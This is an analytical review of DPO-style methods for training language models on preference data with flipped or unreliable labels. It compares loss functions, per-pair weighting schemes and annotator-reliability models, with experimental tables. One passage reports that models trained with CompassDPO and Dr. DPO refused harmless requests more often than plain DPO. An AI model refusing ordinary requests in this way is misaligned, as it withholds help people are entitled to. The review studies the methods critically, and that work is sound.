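With their default settings, the two losses also need no noise rate, provided that the flips are uniform. For γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to −1. If a share ε of the labels are random flips, the average loss is therefore (1 − 2ε) times the clean loss, minus ε. Scaling a loss by a positive factor and shifting it by a constant do not change which model minimises it, so the best model stays the same for any ε below one half. The same holds for Dr. DPO with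 β′ = 1, because minimising it over the whole dataset means maximising the average of σ(m), and σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1.

In exchange, models trained with these losses no longer learn how strong a preference is. If 60% of many labels favour response A, training with the plain loss settles at a margin of 0.41, while training with either of these two keeps raising the margin as if everyone preferred A. As with the flip-probability loss, correct labels also have little effect on a model that has learned something false. At a margin of −3, a correct label has a pull of 0.012 under Hölder-DPO, about a tenth of its pull under the flip-probability loss with η = 0.8.

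### Using the trained model to find flips

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to find suspect labels. They estimate the noise rate from how unevenly σ(m) is spread over the dataset, then flag that share of the pairs, taking those with the lowest σ(m). If the model gives flipped labels a probability of zero and all the others the same positive probability, the estimate equals the share of flipped labels.

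Real models never fit this ideal case exactly, and the formula also counts hard pairs as noise. If no labels are flipped, and σ(m) is 1 for half of the pairs and 0.5 for the other, harder half, the formula with γ = 2 gives a noise rate of 17%.

The first Hölder-DPO experiment trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs. The estimates of ε, the share of flipped pairs, were accurate up to 20% and then levelled off. With 40% flips, the default γ = 2 gave an estimate of 24%. Of the pairs the method flagged, 93% were real flips, but it found only about 55% of all flips. With γ = 6, the estimate was 41% and the method found about 86% of the flips, though 17% of the pairs it flagged were not flips. Users of Hölder-DPO no longer have to guess ε, but they do have to choose γ, and the best choice depends on ε.

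Detection was nearly perfect on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, in which GPT-4 had rewritten low-quality answers. That task is probably easier because a consistent writing style makes the better response easy to identify. On the original HH-RLHF, the method estimated 25% noise. Many of the flagged pairs involved harmful requests where both responses gave the requested information, so neither label was clearly right. Deleting the flagged pairs improved every method that Fujisawa and colleagues tested, and plain DPO on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the raw data.

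### Tests with deliberate flips

The most recent comparison is in *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which adds two controls to ordinary DPO. The first starts after 30% of the training steps. For pairs with strongly negative margins, it replaces part of the loss with the loss for the opposite label, up to an average of 30% per batch. The second pulls the highest 30% of losses in each batch towards the threshold, which weakens their gradients without removing them. When tested separately, the second control helped more. Without the initial delay, CompassDPO could do worse than plain DPO, because early margins give little information about which labels are wrong.

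They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random in about 26,900 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, then trained Pythia-2.8B on the result. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the dataset's preferred answer. The last two columns show how often a separate safety classifier judged the model's answers unsafe.

| Method | Win rate, 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe, 0% flips | Unsafe, 30% |
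|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

CompassDPO had the highest win rate at every flip rate, and Dr. DPO the second highest. But most of their lead over DPO was already present with no labels flipped. As the flip rate rose from 0% to 30%, DPO's win rate fell by 2.4 points, Dr. DPO's by 4.5 and CompassDPO's by 4.8. Hidden errors in the original labels probably don't explain the initial gap, since Cleanlab had flagged only 1.4% of the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF. The table is better evidence that these two losses suit this task and training schedule than that they resist noise. On another model, both also refused harmless requests more often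 than DPO, with Dr. DPO refusing most often.

Conservative DPO (cDPO) and rDPO barely improved on DPO here. Liu and colleagues ran each method with the settings recommended in its original paper, so the assumed noise rate presumably stayed fixed while the real one changed. On unflipped data with the larger Llama-3-8B, the win rates were 59.5% for cDPO, 69.2% for DPO and 82.1% for rDPO. The win rates rose with how far each loss pushes the margins, which suggests that plain DPO was undertrained after one pass through the data.

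Other tests give consistent results for cDPO but not for rDPO. Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF and measured win rates of 45.7% for cDPO, 49.0% for DPO, 53.5% for rDPO and 61.7% for Dr. DPO. The last figure may be unreliable, because Dr. DPO scored only 56.7% without added flips, and flipping labels should not improve a model. Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset and trained an 8-billion-parameter model. rDPO scored 57.4%, slightly below DPO at 58.0%, while Dr. DPO scored 60.6% and Hölder-DPO 63.1%.

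The film-review task shows how much such rankings depend on the set-up. With 40% of preferences flipped, Chowdhury and colleagues report an average reward of 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. Fujisawa and colleagues used the same model and nearly the same data and found Hölder-DPO ahead of rDPO, but Hölder-DPO's reward at the default setting was 0.94, below the 0.99 that Chowdhury and colleagues report for rDPO. In each of the four papers, the proposed method ranks first. Of the older losses, Dr. DPO has performed best in the 2025 and 2026 tests, and cDPO offers little advantage over plain DPO.

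### Why one rate cannot serve two sources

All these experiments flip labels uniformly, but *RE-PO* lists varying expertise, low effort and hostile intent among the causes of label noise, and these differ between sources. Suppose specialists label half of a dataset, with 5% of their labels flipped, and hurried crowd workers label the other half, with 35% flipped. A developer then sets the noise rate in rDPO to the average, 20%.

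If the specialists label programming questions and the crowd workers label everyday conversation, the correction is wrong for both. The effective noise rate is −25% for programming, so those margins grow without limit, and +25% for conversation, where they settle at 1.10. The model therefore learns a large margin in one subject and a modest one in the other, even when the true difference in quality is the same. Assuming a rate of 5% or 35% instead would be right for one group but further off for the other.

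If both groups label the same kinds of pairs, using the average rate removes the bias. Im and Li also expect their theorem to hold for unequal error rates, with ε set to the average. But a single rate still gives every label the same weight. Suppose one specialist prefers response A and four crowd workers prefer B. With the true error rates and independent mistakes, the probability that A is better is about 62%. With a 20% rate for everyone, it is below 2%. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO don't solve this problem, because their weights depend only on the margin, so a specialist's label and a crowd worker's label at the same margin count equally.

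The (1 − 2ε)² rule gives a rough estimate of the loss. If each group supplies 10,000 labels, the specialists' are worth about 8,100 clean labels and the crowd workers' about 900. Pooled at a 20% noise rate, all 20,000 are worth only 7,200, less than the specialists' labels alone, so the developer would do better to discard the crowd workers' labels. Weighting each group by its own reliability would make the same data worth 9,000.

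## Weighting each comparison separately

Many preference datasets do not record who supplied each label, so developers cannot estimate a separate noise rate for each group. They can instead estimate the reliability of each pair from the predictions of the model being trained. If the model has learned from thousands of other pairs and its prediction strongly conflicts with a label, the label may well be flipped. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO implement this idea through the shape of the loss. Other methods assign an explicit number to each pair, and some can reverse a label.

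### Early versions: R3M and ROPO

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) introduced R3M, which can add a correction δ ≥ 0 to any pair's margin at a price of λ per unit:

loss = −log σ(m + δ) + λδ

When the model's scores disagree with a label, a positive δ absorbs part of the mismatch, so the scores need not change as much. Minimising over δ leaves the size of the gradient on the margin at σ(−m), as usual, but caps it at λ. In simulated control tasks with three kinds of label noise, wrong labels were much more common among pairs with a positive δ. But the cap stays the same as the disagreement grows, so a label that is almost certainly wrong still contributes a gradient of size λ. Luo and colleagues chose a different penalty to avoid the resulting bias.

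*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training and filtering. Each pair has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to a fixed share of the number of pairs, such as 80%. The best solution sets every weight to 0 or 1, so at 80% the method drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and trains on the rest.

The plain DPO loss works poorly for this filter because it can differ little between correct and flipped labels. Suppose people prefer response A to B 60% of the time and 30% of the labels are flipped. The recorded labels then favour A only 54% of the time, so a fully trained model gives a correct label a probability of 54% and a flipped one 46%. An error of just 4 percentage points on each pair can reverse that order. ROPO therefore adds a term to the loss that reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions, to about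 a quarter of its peak at the default setting. In one test on summaries with randomly flipped labels, 60% of the labels in the fifth of pairs with the highest ROPO loss were flipped, compared with 34% under the DPO loss. ROPO can discard a label but not reverse it, and the developer has to decide in advance how many to discard.

### FA-DPO: predicting flips from features of the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate how likely a flip is from the properties of a pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the flip-probability loss with a different reliability for each pair:

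η = 1 − ε, with ε = σ(ω₀ + ω · features)

The features are each response's length, its probability under the model, and its implicit reward. For each feature, FA-DPO takes the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them. These six numbers stay the same when the responses swap places, so FA-DPO can learn that annotators make more mistakes on pairs of very unequal length, but not that labels favouring the longer response are more likely to be wrong.

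Training alternates between updating the weights ω and updating the language model. Two theorems support this, but each assumes the other half of the problem is solved. One shows that the language model converges to the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and the other shows that the flip model converges quickly if the language model's preferences are correct.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues simulated label flips that depend on the pair. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from an AI judge's ratings. A randomly initialised logistic model gave each pair a flip probability, and they reversed the label if that probability was at least 80%. They adjusted the model so that 10–40% of all labels changed. With 40% of the labels flipped, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with DPO ranked 65% of clean test pairs correctly, while one trained with FA-DPO ranked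 79% correctly. The test favours FA-DPO because its flip model has the same logistic form as the process that produced the flips. However, the researchers gave FA-DPO only the length features, which made the task harder.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, sort pairs into three states according to the margin alone. Because margins grow during training, they first standardise each one, using running estimates of the mean and standard deviation:

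z = (m − mean) / standard deviation

Three scores then compete, each with a constant that expresses how common the state is at the outset:

clean: constant + z/0.55
flipped: constant − z/0.55
tied: constant − |z|/1.15

A softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, gives the routing weights q. Writing L(m) for the plain loss, as before, the corrected loss is

q_clean L(m) + q_flip L(−m) + q_tie L(−|m|)

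The last term pushes the margin towards zero from either side with a force of at least ½. A soft label of ½ also pushes the margin towards zero, but its force fades as the margin approaches zero. Each update treats the routing weights as constants. The method is plain DPO for the first 7% of training. After that it blends in the corrected loss, up to a share of 85%, and mostly for pairs where one state clearly dominates.

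Because the mean is subtracted, a pair with a below-average margin counts as evidence of a flip even if the model gives its label a probability above 50%. For example, if the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has z = −1, although the model gives its label a probability of 73%. In a run with only 5% of the labels deliberately flipped, the average flip weight was 0.265. Some of that weight may reflect errors in the original data, since an independent reward model scored the rejected response higher in 23% of UltraFeedback's pairs.

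Cho and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback without added flips. The full method won 59.0% of comparisons against DPO, averaged over four test sets. Without the flipped state it won 51.6%, and without the tied state 57.6%. The weight on the tied state rose only slightly with human uncertainty. On a separate dataset with several annotators per pair, it averaged 0.08 where all annotators agreed and 0.10 where most had chosen a tie.

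### RW-DPO: full trust unless the model objects

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, treats the reliability of each label as an unknown to be estimated together with the language model. Let t = 2σ(m) − 1 measure the model's agreement with the label, from −1 (certain it is wrong) to 1 (certain it is right). The flip-probability formula then becomes

P(recorded label) = ½ + (η − ½) t

With one free η per label, this model can explain anything. Whenever t is negative, setting η to zero raises the probability of the recorded label, so the method would reverse every label that the model doubts even slightly. RW-DPO prevents this by charging for distrust. With u = −log η, which is zero at full trust, the penalty is

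λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

The penalty starts with a slope of λ, so when the model's prediction agrees with a label or only mildly contradicts it, reducing trust would add more penalty than it would save in loss, and η stays at exactly 1. The slope then declines to zero, after which reducing trust further adds no penalty, so the penalty is finite even for a complete reversal.

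There is no simple formula for the best η under this penalty, so RW-DPO replaces the penalty with its tangent at the current value. The tangent has slope

s = λ + (log η)/a, or 0 if that is negative

and the new reliability is

η = 1, if t ≥ 0
η = s(1 + |t|) / (2|t|(1 + s)), but at most 1, if t < 0

Repeating the update lowers s as η falls, so a doubted label can lose trust in several steps.

As in PLC-DPO, the margins need a common scale, or a fixed λ would flag more and more pairs as training proceeds. RW-DPO divides each margin by a robust estimate of the spread (1.4826 times the median distance from the median) and computes t from the result, z. It does not subtract the mean, so a negative z still means that the model contradicts the label. A developer sets two constants, the cut c and the saturation level. The cut is the value of −z above which RW-DPO starts to trust a label less, and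 it fixes λ = e^c − 1. The saturation level is the reliability at which reducing trust further adds no penalty. The table shows where the repeated updates settle, calculated from the formulas above.

| Standardised margin z | η with c = 0.85, saturation 0.005 | η with c = 1, saturation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| −2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.57 | 0 |

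The full algorithm first trains the model with DPO, with every η set to 1. It then alternates between updating the reliabilities from the standardised margins and training the model with the flip-probability loss on the raw margins. Starting with DPO also sets the overall sign, which the likelihood does not determine, here or with signed trust.

In simulations with a simple linear preference model, RW-DPO detected flipped labels well when only clear-cut pairs were flipped, flagging about 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. It had much less to gain when labels were flipped at random on pairs of all kinds, where it barely improved on a loss that assumes one flip probability for all labels. The average error in the estimated preferences, relative to their true size, was 0.381 for RW-DPO, 0.385 for the single-probability loss, and 0.632 for DPO. Nearly all of the improvement over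 DPO came from better estimates of the strength of the preferences rather than their direction.

Like the other methods, RW-DPO gives each pair a single number. *PORT* (2026) criticises this approach for ignoring variation within a response, such as a long answer that is sound except for one wrong figure.

### The language-model test

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with 0–30% of the labels flipped at random and three runs per setting. They gave rDPO and conservative DPO the true flip rate. A reward model then compared the answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means equally good. These are the results after two passes through the data:

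| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean, 10–30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO appear to be unaffected by flipped labels. Yet RW-DPO flagged only 30–31% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. It used the settings in the middle column of the earlier table, under which η never falls below 0.54, so it reversed no labels. Luo and colleagues' proof that RW-DPO recovers flipped labels also doesn't cover these settings.

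Flags of this quality cannot explain RW-DPO's 55.1% win rate at 30% noise. If a developer deleted every flagged pair, about half of the deleted labels would be correct, and the noise rate among the remaining pairs would be 26%. Going by the DPO row, that would raise DPO's win rate from 34.5% to only about 38%, even ignoring any harm from the smaller dataset.

PLC-DPO's correction was no better at targeting flipped pairs. Luo and colleagues measured the weight its loss placed on reversed labels (the flip weight) and found that flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of the total at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, exactly the shares expected by chance. However, they had to reconstruct these weights from the finished model, and the shares may have been different earlier in training. In Cho and colleagues' own run with 20% flips, the flip weight averaged over all of training was 0.47 for flipped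 pairs and 0.20 for the others.

### What the gain measures

The win rates for plain DPO suggest part of an answer. While margins are small, each flipped label cancels the push of one correct label, so a pass through data with a flip rate of ε is worth roughly 1 − 2ε clean passes. Luo and colleagues also report win rates after a single pass, and all eight DPO results line up by this measure:

| Passes × (1 − 2ε) | Passes and flip rate | DPO win rate |
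|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 pass, 30% | 26.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 pass, 20% | 30.1 |
| 0.8 | 1 pass, 10% | 33.6 |
| 0.8 | 2 passes, 30% | 34.5 |
| 1.0 | 1 pass, 0% | 37.8 |
| 1.2 | 2 passes, 20% | 41.7 |
| 1.6 | 2 passes, 10% | 45.9 |
| 2.0 | 2 passes, 0% | 50.0 |

In this experiment, random flips seem to harm DPO much as a shorter training run would. A method that moves the model further in the same number of steps will therefore look robust to noise even if it identifies none of the flipped labels. RW-DPO moves the model faster than DPO. After one pass over unflipped labels, its win rate was 48.8%, 11 points above DPO's. With 30% of labels flipped, its lead after one pass was only 5 points.

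Higher ranking accuracy did not go with higher win rates. After two passes with 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO ranked 61.2% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.1% after training on unflipped labels, yet its win rate was higher with the flips. Conservative DPO had the best ranking accuracy at that flip rate, 66.9%, and the lowest win rate. RW-DPO cannot have learned more about what people prefer from extra wrong labels, so the win rate must partly reflect something else, such as how strongly the model applies what it has already learned.

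PLC-DPO's results on other datasets support the same conclusion. Its largest gain over DPO, a win rate of 74.3%, came on the cleaned version of HH-RLHF, where few labels can be wrong. On two other datasets, when no labels were deliberately flipped, it gained almost nothing over DPO, with win rates of 50.6% and 50.2%.

The gain is still useful, because a developer with bad labels would have ended up with a better-rated model by using RW-DPO. After two passes, its lead over DPO was 3 points with no flipped labels and 21 points with 30% flipped. PLC-DPO's advantage does not depend on one judge, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 also preferred its answers to DPO's in a smaller check. It is unclear whether the weights have to be assigned to the right pairs. Shuffling the estimated reliabilities among the pairs before each update would test this. If the win rate held, the method would be working as a general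 change to training rather than by detecting bad labels.

### A model that grades its own training data

These methods contain a feedback loop. If early training gives the model a mild preference for long answers, labels that favour short ones lose weight, the preference grows, and the same labels look even less plausible at the next update. Reversing labels strengthens the loop, because a reversed label trains the model to prefer the longer answer.

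PLC-DPO treats its routing weights as constants within each update, so the model cannot lower its loss by relabelling pairs during that update, but this does not prevent slow drift over many updates. As evidence against such drift, Cho and colleagues report that the first fifth of training contributes only 1.9% of the total correction, and that extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed how well the method separated flipped from unflipped pairs. On 8,000 held-out pairs, the flip weight also predicted where an independent reward model would disagree with the label. All of these checks could miss a bias that the reward model shares, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that errors common to the model and its reference remain a weakness.

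Like CompassDPO, these methods need a delay before they start correcting labels. Without its warm-up and confidence gate, PLC-DPO won only 48.9% of comparisons with DPO, and it was the only variant in that experiment that did worse than no correction. When Xu and colleagues left out FA-DPO's warm-up, ranking accuracy on the cleaned HH-RLHF with 20% of labels flipped fell from 97–99% to 77–85%. RW-DPO's flags also became more accurate with training. Depending on the flip rate, 17–42% of the labels it flagged were real flips after one pass, and 24–50% were after two.

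Waiting too long also makes flipped labels harder to detect. Liang and colleagues found that the gap between the DPO losses on flipped and correct labels narrowed as training went on, presumably because the model had begun to memorise the flipped labels. The best time to judge a label is after the model has learned the general pattern but before it has learned the exceptions, and nobody can observe that moment directly in real data.

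### Why random flips are an easy test

If labels are flipped at random, most labels in any large group of similar pairs are still correct, so the model learns the correct preference and the flipped labels stand out. But errors with a common cause can outnumber the correct labels for a certain kind of pair, and the model then learns the error and flags the correct labels instead.

ROPO handled random flips better than flips that depend on features of the pair in these tests. When Liang and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, its win rate fell only from 91.1% to 87.7%. When Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on features of the pair, a small model trained with ROPO ranked 70.8% of test pairs correctly without added flips and 54.1% with 40%, barely better than the 51.9% for plain DPO. FA-DPO, which models such flips explicitly, scored 70.8%. PLC-DPO also has trouble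 with some patterns of flips. When Cho and colleagues tested it with what they call hard-pair corruption, flipped pairs received a lower average flip weight than the others with 5% of the labels flipped (0.07 against 0.28), and about the same weight with 20% flipped.

The most systematic comparison, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), used simulated robots to test RIME, a method that accepts labels close to the reward model's predictions and flips those far from them. The paper compared uniform label errors with errors concentrated on pairs of similar movements, pairs with very different forces, or pairs that the reward model scored almost equally. With 40% of the labels wrong, a simulated running animal earned an average return of 309 when the errors were uniform and 2 when they fell on pairs with almost equal scores.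 At an error rate of 10%, the concentrated errors did more harm than uniform ones in 83% of cases. Methods with no protection against noise often beat RIME. A method that created extra labels from its own reward model usually did worst, which Li and colleagues suggest may be due to the feedback loop.

Patterned noise can do less harm than uniform noise. At 30% noise, a walking robot earned a return of 625 when the flips depended on force and 363 when they were uniform. In a pole-balancing task, the robot learned to balance from labels by a small vision-language model that got 46% of the pairs wrong, but failed completely when the same share of labels was flipped uniformly. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little damage. Errors do the most harm when they consistently favour a response that is clearly worse.

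RW-DPO's language-model test used only random label flips. In their linear simulations, Luo and colleagues tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference. With 20% of labels flipped, the direction DPO learned was off by 24 degrees and RW-DPO's was off by 22. With 40% flipped, both were off by about 58 degrees, and none of the methods they compared recovered the true direction.

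## Learning the reliability of each annotator

If a dataset records who supplied each label, a developer can estimate one reliability per person instead of one per pair, so each estimate draws on many labels. When a label contradicts the model's prediction, either could be wrong, and a developer can't tell which from that pair alone. A few hundred labels from the same person are usually enough to judge how far to trust that person.

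Suppose a partly trained model ranks 80% of pairs correctly. If its errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors, it will agree with an annotator who is right 90% of the time on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs, and with one who clicks at random on 50%. With 184 labels each, the average in one dataset described below, chance moves these rates by only three or four percentage points, so the two annotators are easy to tell apart.

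A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can estimate the annotators' reliabilities in two ways. If several people label each pair, the developer can estimate the reliabilities from the pattern of votes before any training. Otherwise, the developer estimates them together with the reward model, and one label per pair can be enough.

### Several votes on each pair

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply it to preference data and call the result RGPO. Their annotators can choose response A, response B or a tie. The method assumes that each comparison has one hidden true answer (A, B or tie) and gives each annotator a confusion matrix C, a table of nine probabilities. The entry C(t,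 k) is the probability that the annotator gives the label k when the true answer is t. For example, an annotator who avoids hard choices has high values in the tie column. A single reliability η cannot describe this habit.

Expectation-maximization then alternates between two steps. Given the current matrices, the probability that the true answer to a comparison is t is

γ(t) ∝ π(t) × product of C(t, label) over everyone who labelled it

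where π(t) is the estimated share of comparisons whose true answer is t. Given these probabilities, each annotator's matrix follows from weighted counting:

C(t, k) = (sum of γ(t) where the annotator chose k) / (sum of γ(t) over all the annotator's labels)

The new π(t) is the average of γ(t). No round lowers the probability of the recorded labels, and the procedure converges to a local optimum.

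If five annotators are each right 80% of the time, and ties are ignored, each vote multiplies the odds by 4 in the first step. A 5–0 vote for A gives odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%, that A is better, and a 3–2 vote gives 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the three who chose A are only guessing, their votes don't change the odds, and the two reliable votes for B give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, that B is better. The main reason to use the method is that it can overrule a majority in this way. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when several annotators label the same items and probably have their own systematic biases.

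### From votes to a training weight

RGPO takes the most probable answer as the label and discards comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie. It then weights the remaining pairs by how well reliable annotators agree. An annotator's reliability score q is the average of the three diagonal entries of the confusion matrix. For each pair, RGPO sets aside the tie votes and gives every other vote a share in proportion to q. If P is the total share for A, the weight is

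H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)
s = 1 − H
weight = ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The entropy H is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. The weight multiplies the plain DPO loss, and λ is 1 by default. With equally reliable annotators, this gives:

| Vote | Share P | Agreement s | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.80 | 0.278 | 0.64 |
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.029 | 0.51 |
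| 2–2 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.50 |

Because s is never negative, the weight cannot fall below 0.5. A 3–2 pair counts 58% as much as a unanimous one, although Huang and colleagues describe the weights on contested pairs as minimal. In one of their examples, the four annotators split evenly on a prompt about good ways to keep food warm. RGPO still chooses response A and trains on it with a weight of at least 0.5.

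The weight also discards some information from the first stage. When two reliable annotators, who score 0.8 each, outvote three guessers, who score 0.5 each, B's share of the total score is 1.6/3.1, or 52%. The response pair therefore gets almost the lowest possible weight, although B has a 94% probability of being the better response. Basing the weight on that probability would avoid the problem.

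The score q is also not an accuracy. An annotator who answers without reading scores one third, and one who judges every clear pair correctly but never calls a tie scores two thirds. The 227 annotators in MultiPref, a public dataset of human preferences, had an average q of 0.646.

The scores only partly allow for the difficulty of the pairs each person labelled, although Huang and colleagues argue that they account for it. The model assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on all pairs with the same true answer. A pair that stays evenly balanced between A and B counts half for and half against everyone who labelled it, which lowers good annotators' scores. A later model, GLAD, adds a measure of how easy each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* gives its probability of a correct label as σ(ability × easiness). On an item with an easiness of zero, everyone is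 right half the time, so errors there don't lower anyone's estimated ability.

### What RGPO gained

The MultiPref experiments used 10,461 comparisons with four labels each. Huang and colleagues trained two models on these with DPO and two related methods: SimPO, which needs no reference model, and IPO, which pulls each margin towards a fixed target. The baselines counted every vote equally and left out ties. For evaluation, AI judges compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO:

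| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes counted equally | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Least confident labels removed | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Inferred labels only | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from inferring the labels, and the weights helped only when combined with the inferred labels. A much simpler filter, removing labels that annotators had marked as unsure or as guesses, achieved about half of the Arena-Hard gain.

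Discounting contested pairs more strongly did not help. When s itself served as the weight, so that a 3–2 pair had almost no influence, the length-controlled win rate fell back to 35.5%. Small weights weaken training overall, which could explain that result, but a version with an average weight of 1 reached only 36.4%. The best length-controlled result, 39.1%, came with λ = 3, where the weights run only from 0.50 to 0.66 and pairs therefore count almost equally. (On Arena-Hard, λ = 1 was better.)

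Inferring the labels also removes data. With RGPO, 29% of the MultiPref comparisons counted as ties, up from 12% with equal votes. This left 7,424 pairs for training instead of 9,177, or 19% fewer. The smaller dataset accounts for all of the 19% reduction in training time that Huang and colleagues present as a benefit of cleaner supervision.

Across two datasets, two models and three training methods, RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. Ten of those 15 involved SimPO, which was unstable on this data. On the second dataset, HelpSteer2, SimPO cut Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% before training to 12.3%. With RGPO added, the win rate was 25.6%, still below the starting point. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used the position of each rating in the record instead. The six positions received different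 scores, from 0.479 to 0.699. But because a position doesn't identify a person, the gains on this dataset are weak evidence about the value of knowing who supplied a label.

### One vote on each pair

When each pair has only one label, there are no other votes to compare it with, so a prediction from the pair's content has to take their place. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) combines such a prediction with the annotators' votes. It gives each annotator one flip probability and replaces π(t), which is the same for every comparison, with a prediction based on features of the two items. The prediction acts like one more vote, and if it is accurate enough, a single human label per pair can be enough to estimate the annotators' reliabilities.

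Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) presented an earlier method, Crowd-BT, in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, to rank items such as documents from crowd workers' comparisons. It gives each item a score r instead of using features, and gives each worker one reliability η for all their labels. It estimates the scores and reliabilities together from the flip-probability formula. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) lets annotators differ in noise level and allows some to be adversarial. One version of its model is the Bradley–Terry model with a signed trust α for each annotator.

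Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use the same signed form, σ(α(r_w − r_l)), where w is the item the worker chose and l the other one. (They write β for α.) Trust and reward multiply each other inside the logistic function, which makes the likelihood hard to maximise directly. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, therefore introduces an auxiliary random variable for each comparison, from a family called Pólya-Gamma. Once this variable takes its expected value κ, each label's contribution to the log-likelihood becomes a simple quadratic:

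½x − ½κx², with x = αm and κ = tanh(x/2) / (2x)

With the rewards fixed, the best trust for a worker then has a formula:

α = ½ Σm / (1 + Σκm²)

The sums run over the worker's labels, and m is the margin before multiplication by α. A worker who usually picks the higher-scored item has a positive Σm, one who clicks at random has a sum near zero, and an adversary has a negative sum. With the trusts fixed, BoRaEM solves a set of linear equations for the rewards. It alternates between these two updates, then recomputes κ and starts again.

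The 1 in the denominator comes from a prior that pulls trust towards zero when there is little evidence. If every margin is 1 point in size and the rewards stay fixed, a worker who agrees with the model on 3 of 4 comparisons gets a trust of 0.51, and one who agrees on 75 of 100 gets 1.04. Without the prior, both would get 1.10.

Modelling the workers improves accuracy only slightly on real data that is already fairly clean. In the FaceAge dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments of which of two people was older. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on obvious cases. Plain Bradley–Terry ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly and BoRaEM 79.2%. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, with 19 comparisons per worker, Crowd-BT did best at 70.0%, followed by BoRaEM at 69.6% and plain Bradley–Terry at 68.0%.

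The methods differed more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to FaceAge, up to 44% of all workers. Some spammers chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. BoRaEM and the 2019 models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley–Terry lost much of its accuracy. But every extra parameter has to be estimated from data, and in simulations with 500 workers, no adversaries and as few as four comparisons per worker, the methods that ignored reliability ranked the items better than those that estimated it.

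Some annotators make errors with a recognisable cause. FactorBT, which Shejole and colleagues also tested, assumes that an annotator judges the items on their merits with some probability and otherwise follows irrelevant features, such as position on the screen. How strongly each feature affects the choice can differ between annotators. If response length were included as a feature, FactorBT could describe an annotator who tends to choose the longer answer, though none of these tests tried this.

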